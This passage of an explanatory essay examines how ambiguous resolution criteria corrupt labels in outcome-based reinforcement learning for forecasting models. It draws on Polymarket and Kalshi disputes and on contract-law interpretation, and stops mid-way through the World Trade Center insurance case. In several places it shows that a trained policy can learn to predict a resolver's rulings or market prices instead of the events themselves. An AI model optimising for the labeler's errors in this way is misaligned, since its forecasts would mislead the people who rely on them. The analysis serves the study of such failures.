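# Ambiguous resolution criteria as a weak point in outcome-based rewards

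## Outcome-based rewards and the rulings they depend on

An outcome-based reward is a training signal for an AI model that depends on how something turned out rather than on a judgement of the steps that led there. For example, a model might forecast whether Dallas will reach 84°F tomorrow, and the training program later gives the model a higher reward if the forecast was close to what happened. This approach is appealing mainly because nobody has to grade the model's reasoning and the supply of future events does not run out.

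The training program receives the outcome only as a record, usually a 1 or a 0, produced by a person or program that reads the question, looks at the evidence and decides. Resolution criteria are the written rules for that decision. They specify what counts as the event having occurred, by when, and on what evidence. They are ambiguous when two careful readers can agree on all the facts and still disagree on the answer, so that the model's reward depends on which reader makes the decision.

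Much of the vocabulary comes from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. The resolver is the person, committee, vote, program or model that applies the criteria. Its decision, called the ruling, can be yes, no or an annulment. An annulment means that nobody can settle the question, so it produces no score. A ruling becomes a label once it enters the training data. The ruling may differ from what happened, but training proceeds the same way if it does.

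### From an answer to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, the attempt receives a numerical reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing actions. In the usual setup for language models, as described in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), each action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the text written so far, and the reward arrives only when the response is complete.

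*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training methods for open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, for training in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. The checker, or verifier, compares an answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or tests whether a response obeyed a stated constraint. A correct response earns a fixed amount and anything else earns zero. A verifier is one kind of resolver, and its rulings are unusually easy to make because the answer key exists before the model begins.

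A verifier's ruling on a response can differ from the truth. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two. For a prompt x and a response y, R(x, y) is 1 when the verifier accepts the response, and c(x, y) is 1 when the response is correct. Training maximises the average of R, and c does not appear in the objective, so a wrong response that the verifier accepts earns the same reward as a correct one.

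Forecasts about the world also involve both an event and a ruling on it. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training forecasting agents, defines a question as a description of an event in ordinary language plus a finite list of outcomes, exactly one of which must come true. A resolution criterion then specifies how to determine which one did. The paper's proofs start from the outcome, Y, that the criterion gives. The formalism has no separate symbol for the event itself and cannot represent a criterion that two people would apply differently.

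### Scoring a probability

A good forecaster seldom answers a plain yes or no, so the reward has to grade a probability. Nearly all such rewards use the Brier score or the log score. If p is the forecast probability of yes and y is the label (1 for yes, 0 for no), the Brier score is the squared error, (p − y)². It runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (certain and wrong). Lower is better, so training systems use its negative, or one minus it, as the reward. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the labeled answer, which is ln p for a yes and ln(1 − p) for a no.

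*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a model to search the web before forecasting, gives a worked example. The question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30. The model gave a probability of 0.20 and the ruling was no, for a Brier score of 0.04 and a reward of 0.96. If the ruling had been yes, the same forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.64 and a reward of 0.36. The log scores would be −0.22 for a no ruling and −1.61 for a yes.

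The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If a forecast gives a probability of 0.001 and the question resolves yes, the Brier score is just under the maximum penalty of 1. The log score is −6.9, and it falls without limit as the forecast approaches zero. Mantic, a forecasting company, tried both scores on the training service of the AI firm Thinking Machines. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, reports steadier training with the Brier score, possibly because its range is bounded.

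Both are proper scoring rules, which means that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Suppose the label will be 1 with probability q. A forecaster who reports p can expect

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can't affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q. If q is 0.3, honestly reporting 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 0.1 or 0.5 worsens it to 0.25. But q is the probability of the *label*, which is also the probability of the event if rulings track events. If they don't, the forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting the ruling rather than the event.

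### Comparing several attempts at one question

A single score is hard to learn from. A reward of 0.36 could mean a poor forecast or a sound one that met with an unlikely event. The common remedy is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), first appeared in the paper *DeepSeekMath*. The policy makes several attempts at the same question, with some randomness so that they differ, and the training program compares each reward with the group's mean:

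$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here G is the number of attempts, r_i is the reward of attempt i, and A_i is its advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that attempt more likely next time, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose four attempts produce forecasts of 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.80, with the negative Brier score as the reward:

| Forecast | Reward if ruling is no | Advantage | Reward if ruling is yes | Advantage |
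|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.01 | +0.215 | −0.81 | −0.385 |
| 0.30 | −0.09 | +0.135 | −0.49 | −0.065 |
| 0.40 | −0.16 | +0.065 | −0.36 | +0.065 |
| 0.80 | −0.64 | −0.415 | −0.04 | +0.385 |

The forecast of 0.40 gains slightly under either ruling because it lies near the middle of the group. Each of the other three gains under one ruling and loses under the other. The reasoning that led to 0.80 becomes less likely after a no and more likely after a yes, and the policy gets no other information about which ruling was correct.

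GRPO as first published also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which harms predictions of uncertain events. Bereket and Leskovec simulated twenty categories of question, each with a known rate of yes answers. With the division, the policy gave the lowest available probability to every category with a rate below one half and the highest to every category with a rate above it. Without the division, it learned the true rates. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. When they trained a real language model to predict the results of gene-disruption experiments, the figures were 0.292 and 0.036.

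This happens because, once the policy leans towards high probabilities, the rewards for its attempts vary much more after a no than after a yes. Dividing by the spread of rewards therefore shrinks the penalty for being confidently wrong more than the reward for being right. Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes, where the division can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or move probability from one outcome to another. Their system and Mantic's both subtract the mean without dividing by the spread.

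Forecasting also differs from maths training in how wrong labels affect the policy. When the reward is simply right or wrong, and all the attempts at a question succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. A verifier that wrongly rejects every attempt at a maths problem therefore wastes the problem but teaches nothing false. In forecasting, two different probabilities always earn different Brier rewards, so Mantic found ties within a group extremely rare. Nearly every label therefore changes the policy, even when the label is wrong.

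### From maths to world events

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 settled yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date when it was open and gave the model the question and some news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score of the model's forecast against Polymarket's final outcome. They used each question only once, in date order, because a second pass would have let the model memorise the answers. In a second round of experiments, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles.

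On 1,265 later questions, the best version, which combined seven forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.190. The untrained model scored 0.215, and OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices were much more accurate, at 0.151. The best version used ReMax, a relative of GRPO that subtracts a learned baseline instead of the group mean, but GRPO without the division came close, at 0.192. The overconfidence problem also appeared in these experiments, outside a simulation. Standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts in the top or bottom tenth of the probability scale, compared with 7.9% for the version without the division.

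In all of this work, the questions had closed and the answers were recorded before training began, and the headlines given to the model were fixed in advance. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, instead built a system that waits for the answers.

### One question through FutureWorld

One example question in FutureWorld asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be between 84 and 85°F. It begins as an entry on one of the 72 websites that FutureWorld scans for upcoming events, and a template turns the entry into a yes-or-no question. A language model then screens the day's questions and removes those that are sensitive, of little use, or impossible to resolve objectively because they rely on rumours, private information or ambiguous wording. On average, about 2,047 questions a day remain. A clustering step picks 500 of them from different domains, with few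 near-duplicates.

At 20:00 the system issues the questions. The policy, one of three small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, must search the web at least once before giving a probability. It makes four attempts at each question. FutureWorld stores each attempt in full, including the searches, results, reasoning and final probability. It can't reward the attempts until the questions have outcomes.

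The next evening the system searches for outcomes, using retrieval rules that depend on each question's source. If it finds the Dallas temperature, it labels the four stored attempts with a 1 or a 0, computes the negative Brier score for each (an attempt without a valid probability gets −1, the lowest possible reward), and runs the GRPO update. The update skips the text the search engine returned, since the policy didn't write it. If the four forecasts were those in the table above, the temperature reading would determine which column of advantages applied.

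Over five days of observation, FutureWorld could not retrieve an answer for 35.65% of its questions at the scheduled time, in some cases because the event had been postponed or cancelled. The system discards these questions permanently, even if the answer appears a day later. Han and colleagues regret the wasted computation and supervision. Discarding the questions also skews the policy's training data toward events with prompt, machine-readable outcomes, because events with slow or disputed outcomes drop out.

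The training appears to work. After eight days, Han and colleagues tested the starting model and the eight daily versions on the same 500 questions on the same day. Accuracy generally rose from version to version, and both the Brier score and the calibration error fell. The gain is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, FutureWorld does not block prediction-market sites, so a policy could improve partly by learning to look up the odds. Afifi and colleagues found that every model they tested moved towards the market price when given one. Second, the test presumably gets its answers in the same way as the training does, so a model that learned to reproduce systematic errors in the lookup would score better on both.

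### A frozen model as the resolver

A short program can look up a temperature, but most news events can't be checked by finding a number in a known place. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to determine outcomes in *Future-as-Label*. They collected news articles up to a cutoff date and generated yes-or-no questions about later events in politics, economics, company affairs and other fields. The predictor, Qwen3-32B, was the policy being trained, and it received only articles from before the cutoff. The resolver, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, used later news and archive material to determine whether each event had occurred. Training did not change the resolver, and it had no access to the predictor's forecasts. They discarded questions that the resolver could not settle with high confidence.

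That left 5,620 questions, 5,120 for training and 500 for testing. The predictor answered each training question four times and received the log score of each answer as its reward. Its probabilities were clipped to between 0.001 and 0.999 so that no single mistake could bring an unlimited penalty. Training used GRPO, subtracting the group's mean reward but not dividing by the standard deviation.

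The strongest evidence that the model got better at predicting events comes from 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, a forecasting platform. On these questions, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, scored 0.211. Before training, the model was only slightly better than answering 0.5 to everything, which scores 0.25, but the improvement is large and holds on questions from outside the pipeline. On the 500 generated questions, the score improved from 0.243 to 0.198. This is weaker evidence because Gemini resolved both these questions and the training data, so the model may have learned to predict Gemini's rulings rather than events.

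Turtel and colleagues (2026) argue that separating the roles contains the harm from bad rulings. Because the resolver never sees the forecasts, they argue, its errors add noise that the policy cannot influence. The policy indeed cannot influence the errors, but they are noise only if they are random. If the resolver consistently misreads one type of question, the policy can learn that pattern without influencing the resolver.

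Later systems have mostly changed how the policy gets its evidence, and still treat the ruling as given. Ye and colleagues train one policy to search and forecast at several dates before each question closes. Their Brier score, which sums the errors over all options and so runs higher than the two-outcome version, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. Afifi and colleagues also put the search inside the training loop and cut calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. Their trained model's overall Brier score of 0.254 narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but a forecaster who always answered 0.5 would have beaten both on these deliberately uncertain questions.

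Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* now provides the method as a recipe, with code, data and a prompt that has a slot for the resolution criteria. In its run with the model Qwen3.8-27B, the reward on later questions (one minus the Brier score) rose from 0.800 to 0.829, while a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.750. The recipe derives its criteria from market names. For a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid, the whole criterion is that the market resolves yes "if this condition occurs: Real Madrid."

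### Where a ruling can depart from the event

Between the event and the label there are four places where the two can come apart:

- The wording of the question or its criteria can leave open what counts. "Real Madrid" presumably means that Real Madrid wins, but not whether a win in extra time would do.
- The evidence can be missing or mistaken, or two sources can disagree. Dallas has more than one weather station, and the example question does not name one.
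- The resolver can misread a clear criterion, overlook the article that settles the matter, or stand to gain from one of the answers.
- Timing can change the answer even when everything else is in order, through a deadline without a time zone, a lookup that comes too early, or a figure that its publisher later revises. Han and colleagues tell the agents in their benchmark not to worry about apparent time conflicts in a question, since different time zones may explain them.

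## How the wording of a question fails to settle it

The wording of the question has the fullest public record of the four places where a label can fail to match the event, because people who lose money over how a question is interpreted tend to publish the rule and argue about it. The cases below come from two prediction markets. On Polymarket's international site, anyone can propose a ruling by putting up a bond, and anyone can challenge it. After a second challenge, the holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the answer. Kalshi, a US exchange, settles its own contracts under rules that it files with its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

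The wording of a question fails to settle it in five main ways. A word can be vague. An event can have several stages, and the criteria may not say which one counts. The criteria can omit a date by which the evidence must exist. The title can conflict with the full rules. The outcome can also be one that the criteria don't cover. The sums below are trading volumes unless stated otherwise. Volume counts a contract each time it changes hands, so it can be much larger than what traders stood to win or lose.

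### A vague word: Zelensky's suit

Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, wore military-style clothes during the war with Russia and had linked wearing a suit again to the war's end. In April 2025 Polymarket opened a market on whether he would wear one before June. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* describes it as "a leveraged bet on peace", with Yes shares trading at around 6 cents and paying $1 if the answer is yes.

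A later market, covering May 22 to June 30, would resolve Yes if Zelensky was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit", with "a consensus of credible reporting" as the resolution source. *The Fraudulent Resolution of the Polymarket “Zelenskyy Suit” Market*, which argues the Yes side, includes this wording. The footage also had to be authentic and public within the same dates, according to *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*, a report by the crypto news site The Defiant. The rule did not define a suit.

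On June 24 Zelensky came to the NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket and trousers. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* (2025) describes them as apparently cut from the same fabric, but less traditional in shape than Western tailoring. 404 Media mentions a button-up shirt. The BBC reported that he had swapped fatigues for a "black suit", and PBS and *The New York Times* also called it a suit, according to Bankless.

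The Yes side could therefore point to the matching garments and the press, while the No side could point to an identical market that had resolved No even though Zelensky wore a similar black outfit in May, while it was open. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports a menswear expert's view, given to *Wired*, that the outfit met the technical definition but that "most people would not think of that as a suit." Both points seem right, and the rule didn't specify whether to use a tailor's definition or the ordinary one. Zelensky's original promise doesn't help much either, since the Ukrainian word for a suit also covers uniforms and coordinated outfits.

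The clause about credible reporting did not settle the question because it can be read in two ways. On one reading, reporting determines both the facts and the meaning of "suit", so a suit is whatever reputable journalists call a suit, and Yes wins easily. On the other, reporting determines only the facts. Nobody denied that Zelensky wore these clothes on June 24, so the voters still have to decide what "suit" means.

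The market first resolved Yes, on July 1, but after nine days and several disputes the final ruling was No. DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* put the market at $14 million near the start of the argument. 404 Media put the sum at stake above $160 million a few hours before the final judgement, and the total reached $242 million. More than 57% of that, or about $138 million, was traded in the last six days, after the market should have settled. By then every trader could look at the photographs, so they were betting on the ruling.

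A training question about whether a city will see "major protests" by Friday has the same weakness, and the policy's best strategy is to learn what the resolver counts as major. The label can also depend on when somebody collects it. A program that looked up the suit market on July 1 could have stored a 1, but two weeks later it would have stored a 0.

### An undefined threshold: Ukraine's mineral deal

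In early 2025 the United States and Ukraine were negotiating over American access to Ukrainian minerals, and Polymarket ran several markets on whether they would reach a deal. The one that caused trouble, which drew $7 million, was on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's deal before April.

"Agree" is unclear for a different reason than "suit", because ordinary English uses it for most stages of making a deal. Negotiators agree to pursue a deal, then agree on terms, then agree on a text, then sign it, and a legislature may have to ratify it. Each stage is fairly easy to recognise, but a rule that uses the verb has to name the stage it means.

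Polymarket's rules for related markets on the same negotiations show how loosely it had set the threshold. One market would resolve Yes if the two countries "agree to any deal" involving Ukrainian minerals. Under another's rules, an announcement of a deal would count "regardless of if/when the deal is enacted", with official information from the two governments as the source. Both sets of rules are quoted from copies kept by Struct (2025), a site that tracks Polymarket trading.

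Some official information came in March, when the two governments said that they "had agreed to conclude as soon as possible" a comprehensive minerals agreement, according to a Reuters report that Fidelity carried as *Trump says US will sign Ukraine minerals deal soon*. Earlier, ABC News had reported that the countries had agreed terms on a deal that Zelensky might sign on a trip to Washington, according to a summary by USSC, an Australian research centre. The trip went badly and nobody signed. A Yes voter could cite the March statement, which contained the very word in the question. A No voter could reply that the statement only described a plan to conclude a deal that did not yet exist.

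Polymarket sided with No, issuing a clarification that a Yes would be premature because the countries had reached no mutual agreement, but the market still resolved Yes. The price of Yes rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, as CoinDesk reported in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, and one large token holder cast a substantial share of the Yes votes. Polymarket conceded that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users and our clarification" but refused refunds because "this wasn't a market failure", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

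That title blames manipulation, and the large holder's votes are a reason to take the charge seriously. But the wording made the result possible, because a voter who wanted a Yes could defend it with a government statement. That would have been much harder if the question had required a signature. Polymarket seems to have drawn the same conclusion. According to Struct, its next market on the subject, which opened on March 31 and drew $11 million, required the countries to "enact or sign" a deal and defined "enacted" as officially signed or otherwise formally adopted by both parties. It also made later ratification irrelevant.

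"Meet" is another verb with an unstated threshold. Kalshi ran a market on whom Trump would meet with in 2025 and ruled No on Justin Trudeau, the former Canadian prime minister. A trader, Nicolas Pernas, sued in August 2026, alleging that the ruling was improper. The judge refused an emergency order and the case is pending, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Litigation Tracker* (2026).

Afifi and colleagues used the example of a forecasting question on whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran. The wording doesn't settle whether envoys talking through a mediator in separate rooms would count as a meeting. If that happens and the question is used to train a policy, one resolver will reward a high forecast and another will reward a low one.

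### No date for the evidence: Strategy's bitcoin

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is a company known for buying and holding bitcoin. Polymarket offered a market on whether "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026", with a cutoff at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time. Between May 26 and May 31, the company sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million, at an average net price of $77,135 each, in its first sale since 2022. It disclosed the sale on June 1 in an 8-K, a form US companies file to report significant events.

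The seller gave the dates and the amount in a regulatory filing, and "sells any Bitcoin" is a plain criterion. But the evidence became public a day after the deadline, and the criteria did not settle whether that was too late.

Two traders or groups of traders challenged successive proposals to resolve the market as No, which sent the question to a vote. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes the arguments. Yes holders relied on the sale dates in the filing. One of them had staked $19,610 at roughly 11 cents a share and stood to collect about $200,000. Polymarket told voters in a bulletin that neither the company, nor blockchain data, nor credible reporting had confirmed a sale in time, and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify." While the vote was pending in early June, the market's volume exceeded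 $60 million and Yes shares traded at about 12 cents.

Polymarket's position has some merit, because a market has to pay people at some point. If later evidence always counts, the resolver can never be quite sure of a No, because a company might disclose a May sale in July. It is workable to count only evidence available by the deadline, and the suit market did this by requiring the footage to be public within the market's dates. But traders in the Strategy market learned of the rule from a bulletin written after the dispute had begun. Without that rule, "sells by May 31" most naturally refers to the date of the sale.

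A No on the May market would also make the record odd. Polymarket's markets on the same question with deadlines of June 30 and December 31 both resolved Yes without a dispute, so anyone who reconstructed events from the three rulings would conclude that Strategy first sold in June.

A training program that looks up answers at a fixed time, and records a no when it finds no report, routinely mislabels events that happened but hadn't yet been reported. If a sale has a probability of 0.3, and 60% of sales are reported before the lookup, the label is 1 with probability 0.18. The policy then maximizes its expected reward by forecasting 0.18, the probability that the sale happens and is reported in time, rather than 0.3, the probability that it happens.

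### A title that conflicts with the rules: Khamenei

In January 2026 Kalshi opened a market titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", with separate contracts for several deadlines. According to the summary on the market page, a contract would resolve to Yes if Khamenei, then Iran's Supreme Leader, "leaves office before March 1, 2026", or before that contract's later deadline.

The full rules had an exception, which Kalshi calls a death carveout. If a leader "leaves solely because they have died", Kalshi would pay both sides according to the "last traded price (prior to the death)". A Yes contract that had last traded at 29 cents would pay 29 cents instead of a dollar, and the matching No contract would pay 71 cents. Kalshi included the exception because US commodities law prohibits contracts that allow direct profit from death or assassination (Chepkova, 2026, *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes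 Legal Headache for Kalshi*).

On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei. Trading continued until 2:59 p.m. Eastern time. During the day Kalshi posted on X that the odds of Khamenei being out had "surged to 68%". At about 10 p.m. Kalshi closed the market and applied the exception. Polymarket, whose international site operates outside those US rules, resolved its similar market as Yes.

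Adam Risch and Yonatan Gliksman sued on March 5 on behalf of everyone who held Yes contracts when trading stopped. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), they put the market's volume at about $54 million and argue that anyone would take "leaves office" to include dying in office, particularly for an 85-year-old autocrat with an American fleet nearby. They allege that the summary contained no exception and that Kalshi added a prominent warning only after the strikes had begun. Risch had bought 255 contracts for the April 1 deadline at 28 cents each, ten days before the attack.

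Itay Golan filed a similar suit in New York on March 24. According to his *Class Action Complaint* (2026), he held 1,436 Yes contracts for the April deadline, which had cost about $575 before fees. They paid 29 cents each, or $416.44 in total, while a full Yes would have paid $1,436.

Golan also complains that Kalshi gave him inconsistent accounts of the price. It settled his contracts at 29 cents, but one message put the price at 1:14 a.m. at 2 cents for Yes and 98 cents for No. The two figures may be for contracts with different deadlines, since contracts expiring the next day would have been much cheaper than those with another month to run. Risch and Gliksman also object that the rules never defined the "last traded price" or explained how Kalshi would choose the moment. Even the exception therefore left it unclear which price applied, and that could matter a good deal on a day when prices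 were moving fast.

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, defended the company in a statement reproduced in *One Final(?) Look At Iran Prediction Markets*, from the newsletter nexteventhorizon. He wrote that the exception had been in the published rules from the outset, was in a 2025 filing with the CFTC, and had always appeared on the market page. By his account, the green warning box added after the strikes highlighted the exception without changing the rules. He also asked readers to imagine a trader who had read the rules, bought No because of the exception, and then watched Kalshi ignore it because the other side was unhappy.

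Ruling Yes would have rewarded the people who read only the summary at the expense of those who read everything. But Kalshi wrote the summary, and on the night of the ruling it told users by email that many of them "did not have a full understanding of the rules for this market". Mansour maintains that the page showed the exception throughout, and screenshots and web logs should be enough to settle whether it did.

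The reimbursements grew over the following days. In its February 28 email, Kalshi promised to refund fees and to cover the losses of people who had bought after the death at more than the settlement price. In a later statement, Mansour extended this to all net losses on the market, including those of people who had sold before settlement, and said that no trader ended up out of pocket. Kalshi took a substantial loss on the reimbursements. It also promised to put such exceptions in the titles of future markets. The plaintiffs want more than their stakes back because they read the market's terms as meaning that they won.

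No court has decided which text governs. Risch and Gliksman filed in California, but their case is now in the federal court in Manhattan, as is Golan's. DeFi Rate, which last checked the dockets on August 28, 2026, lists both cases as pending.

The same conflict arises in training when the policy is given only a title but the label comes from the full rules. A forecast of 0.95 that Khamenei would be out by April 1 gets a Brier score of 0.0025 if the label is Yes. The score is 0.44 if the program copies Kalshi's settlement price of 0.29 into the label, and 0.90 if it rounds that price down to a No.

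### A state of the world nobody foresaw: the missing source

Question writers usually name an evidence source and assume it will still be available when the question resolves. The source can stop publishing, change its method, go behind a paywall or withdraw its consent, and few questions include instructions for those cases.

Kalshi came close to this problem in August 2026. Its contracts on US flight cancellations relied on a count from FlightAware, a flight-tracking service. On August 10 FlightAware sued, accusing Kalshi of using its data, name and trademarks without permission. It dropped the suit a day later but kept the right to sue again. *Kalshi Notches Another Legal Win as Feds Step Up Jurisdictional Defense* (2026) reports that Kalshi left the market open and reworded the contract so that it no longer named FlightAware directly as the source.

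This never became a dispute over a ruling, but it could have. Suppose a contract pays if airlines cancel more than 1,000 flights. FlightAware counts 1,020, but another tracker counts 980 because it leaves out flights cancelled the day before. Someone who bought under the old wording could fairly claim that FlightAware's count decides the outcome, while someone who bought the next day could claim that it doesn't. Both would hold the same contract, so the exchange would have to rule against one of them or void the bet.

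Cancelled and postponed events create the same gap. A question about who wins Saturday's match has no answer if a storm moves the match to Tuesday and the criteria don't cover postponement. Ye and colleagues define a question as having exactly one listed outcome that comes true, so by their definition this question's list of outcomes is incomplete.

In training, this defect mostly appears as missing data, as with the questions FutureWorld discarded. Discarding them is safer than forcing a yes or no, which would give the policy a definite label for something that never happened.

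### How common disputes are

Polymarket says that 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote, but the number of disputes is still large. The Defiant reported at the start of June 2026 that Polymarket had already logged more than 1,150 disputed markets that year, between seven and eight a day and more than in the whole of 2025.

The figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 0.2% is the share of all contracts that go to a vote. The 1,150 is a count of disputes, including those that end before a vote, since a first challenge leads only to a fresh proposal. If all 1,150 had gone to a vote, a rate of 0.2% would imply 575,000 contracts. If half had, it would imply about 288,000.

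Neither number is a good estimate of how often wording fails. Some disputes arise only because a proposer got the facts wrong or proposed a ruling too early, and many ambiguous questions never cause a dispute. If Zelensky had worn his usual fatigues throughout June, no one would have argued over the missing definition of a suit. A challenge also costs money. CoinDesk gives the standard bond for proposing a ruling as $750, so a trader with $50 at stake has little reason to get involved.

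A platform that lists very many sports contracts will also have a tiny overall dispute rate, even if its political questions often end in dispute, because the score of a match rarely needs interpreting. Sports make up about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, by the company's own account. Political questions can still attract very large sums. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* reported that more than $170 million had gone into Polymarket bets on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, and that their aftermath had again raised doubts about whether platforms could settle such contracts cleanly.

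The dispute rate that matters for training is the rate among the training questions, which are often closer to the political end of the range. The 5,120 training questions in *Future-as-Label* came from news about politics, economics and company affairs. At a rate of 0.2%, about ten of them would be disputed, and at 5%, 256 would be. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, because questions generated for training have no traders who would lose money and file a challenge when a resolver picks one of two defensible readings.

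## How contract law decides whether a condition was met

In contract law, a condition is an event that must happen before somebody owes a payment. Zelensky wearing a suit was the condition in one Polymarket contract, and in a separate contract a company promised $400 million if a regulator cleared a surgical robot. Judges have ruled on disputed conditions for centuries and, unlike most resolvers, they publish their reasons. A training program can copy some, but not all, of their methods to settle an unclear training question.

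### The tools, roughly in order

American courts differ in the details, but a judge usually starts with the words and works outwards.

1. The judge looks for a plain meaning. If the words have only one reasonable reading, the judge applies it and stops there.
2. If they have more than one, context may help. The rest of the document can narrow a word, and so can trade usage, the way people in that business normally use it.
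3. Next comes outside evidence of what the parties intended, such as letters, drafts, prices and later conduct. Many courts look at this only after finding the words ambiguous, and a jury may then have to choose between the readings.
4. If the meaning is still unclear, the judge may read the words against whoever wrote them. Lawyers call this *contra proferentem*. It mostly serves as a tie-breaker for standard forms that the other side had no chance to negotiate, and it would be a natural argument in the Khamenei lawsuits, since Kalshi wrote both the summary and the full rules.
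5. Good faith is an unwritten duty not to defeat the purpose of the bargain. A court can use it to fill a gap in the text.
6. Under the prevention doctrine, a party that causes a condition to fail can't benefit from the failure. If a homeowner promises to pay a painter once an inspector approves the work, and then locks the inspector out, the homeowner still owes the money.

Good faith and the prevention doctrine concern how people behave after signing more than what the words mean. They become important when one party controls the outcome.

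### What is chicken?

In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp*, Judge Friendly (1960) had to decide what "chicken" meant in two contracts from May 1957. A Swiss company had ordered frozen chicken in two sizes from a New York exporter. The larger birds (2½ to 3 pounds) turned out to be stewing chickens, which are older and better suited to soup. The buyer argued that "chicken" meant a young bird fit for broiling or frying.

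Dictionaries gave both meanings, so Friendly turned to the rest of the contract. The buyer argued that the smaller birds had to be young, because old ones don't come in that size, and so the larger birds had to be young too. Friendly was not persuaded, because a seller could fill an order for apples in two sizes with two kinds of apple. The exporter had a better argument from the words "Grade A, Government Inspected", which pointed towards Department of Agriculture regulations that list six classes of chicken, including "Hen or stewing chicken or fowl".

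The negotiations didn't help the buyer much either. Its cables were mostly in German but used the English word "chicken", which the buyer said it had chosen because the German *Huhn* covers both broilers and soup hens. But the exporter's representative testified that when he asked the buyer's go-between what kind of chickens the buyer wanted, the answer was "any kind of chickens".

Because the exporter was new to the poultry business, the buyer could rely on trade usage only by proving either that the exporter knew of the usage or that it was so well established that anyone would know it. One of the buyer's witnesses, who bought for Swiss cooperatives, testified that he would take "chicken" to mean a broiler, but in his own orders he wrote "broiler" when he wanted one. A witness for the exporter testified that chicken was "everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey."

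The price also supported the exporter's case. The contract price was 33 cents a pound, when larger broilers cost 35 to 37 cents and the exporter had bought stewing chickens at 30. The buyer could hardly have expected the exporter to sell broilers at a loss.

Friendly dismissed the claim because the buyer had the burden of proving the narrower meaning of "chicken" and had not met it. He did not rule that the word always includes stewing chicken. If a training set included the question "Did the exporter deliver chicken?", the label would be 1, the same as if all the witnesses had agreed, so it would not show that the burden of proof had decided the case. A question that resolves No unless somebody confirms the event also has a burden of proof, which always falls on the Yes side.

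### One attack or two

In July 2001 Silverstein Properties, which was taking a 99-year lease on the World Trade Center, bought about $3.5 billion of insurance "per occurrence" from roughly two dozen insurers. On September 11 hijackers flew a plane into each of the two towers. Silverstein could recover up to $3.5 billion if the attacks were one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they were two. The basic facts were not in doubt, but PropertyCasualty360's *Was WTC Loss Just One Occurrence?* (2002) describes an informal poll in which insurance editors disagreed about the answer.

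The answer depended on the wording of each insurer's policy, but nearly all the insurers had issued only binders, which are short temporary contracts that leave most terms unstated. The courts therefore had to work out which longer form each binder implied. Silverstein's broker, Willis, had sent out its own form, WilProp, under which all losses from "one series of similar causes" counted as one occurrence. One insurer, Travelers, had insisted on its own form, which did not define "occurrence".

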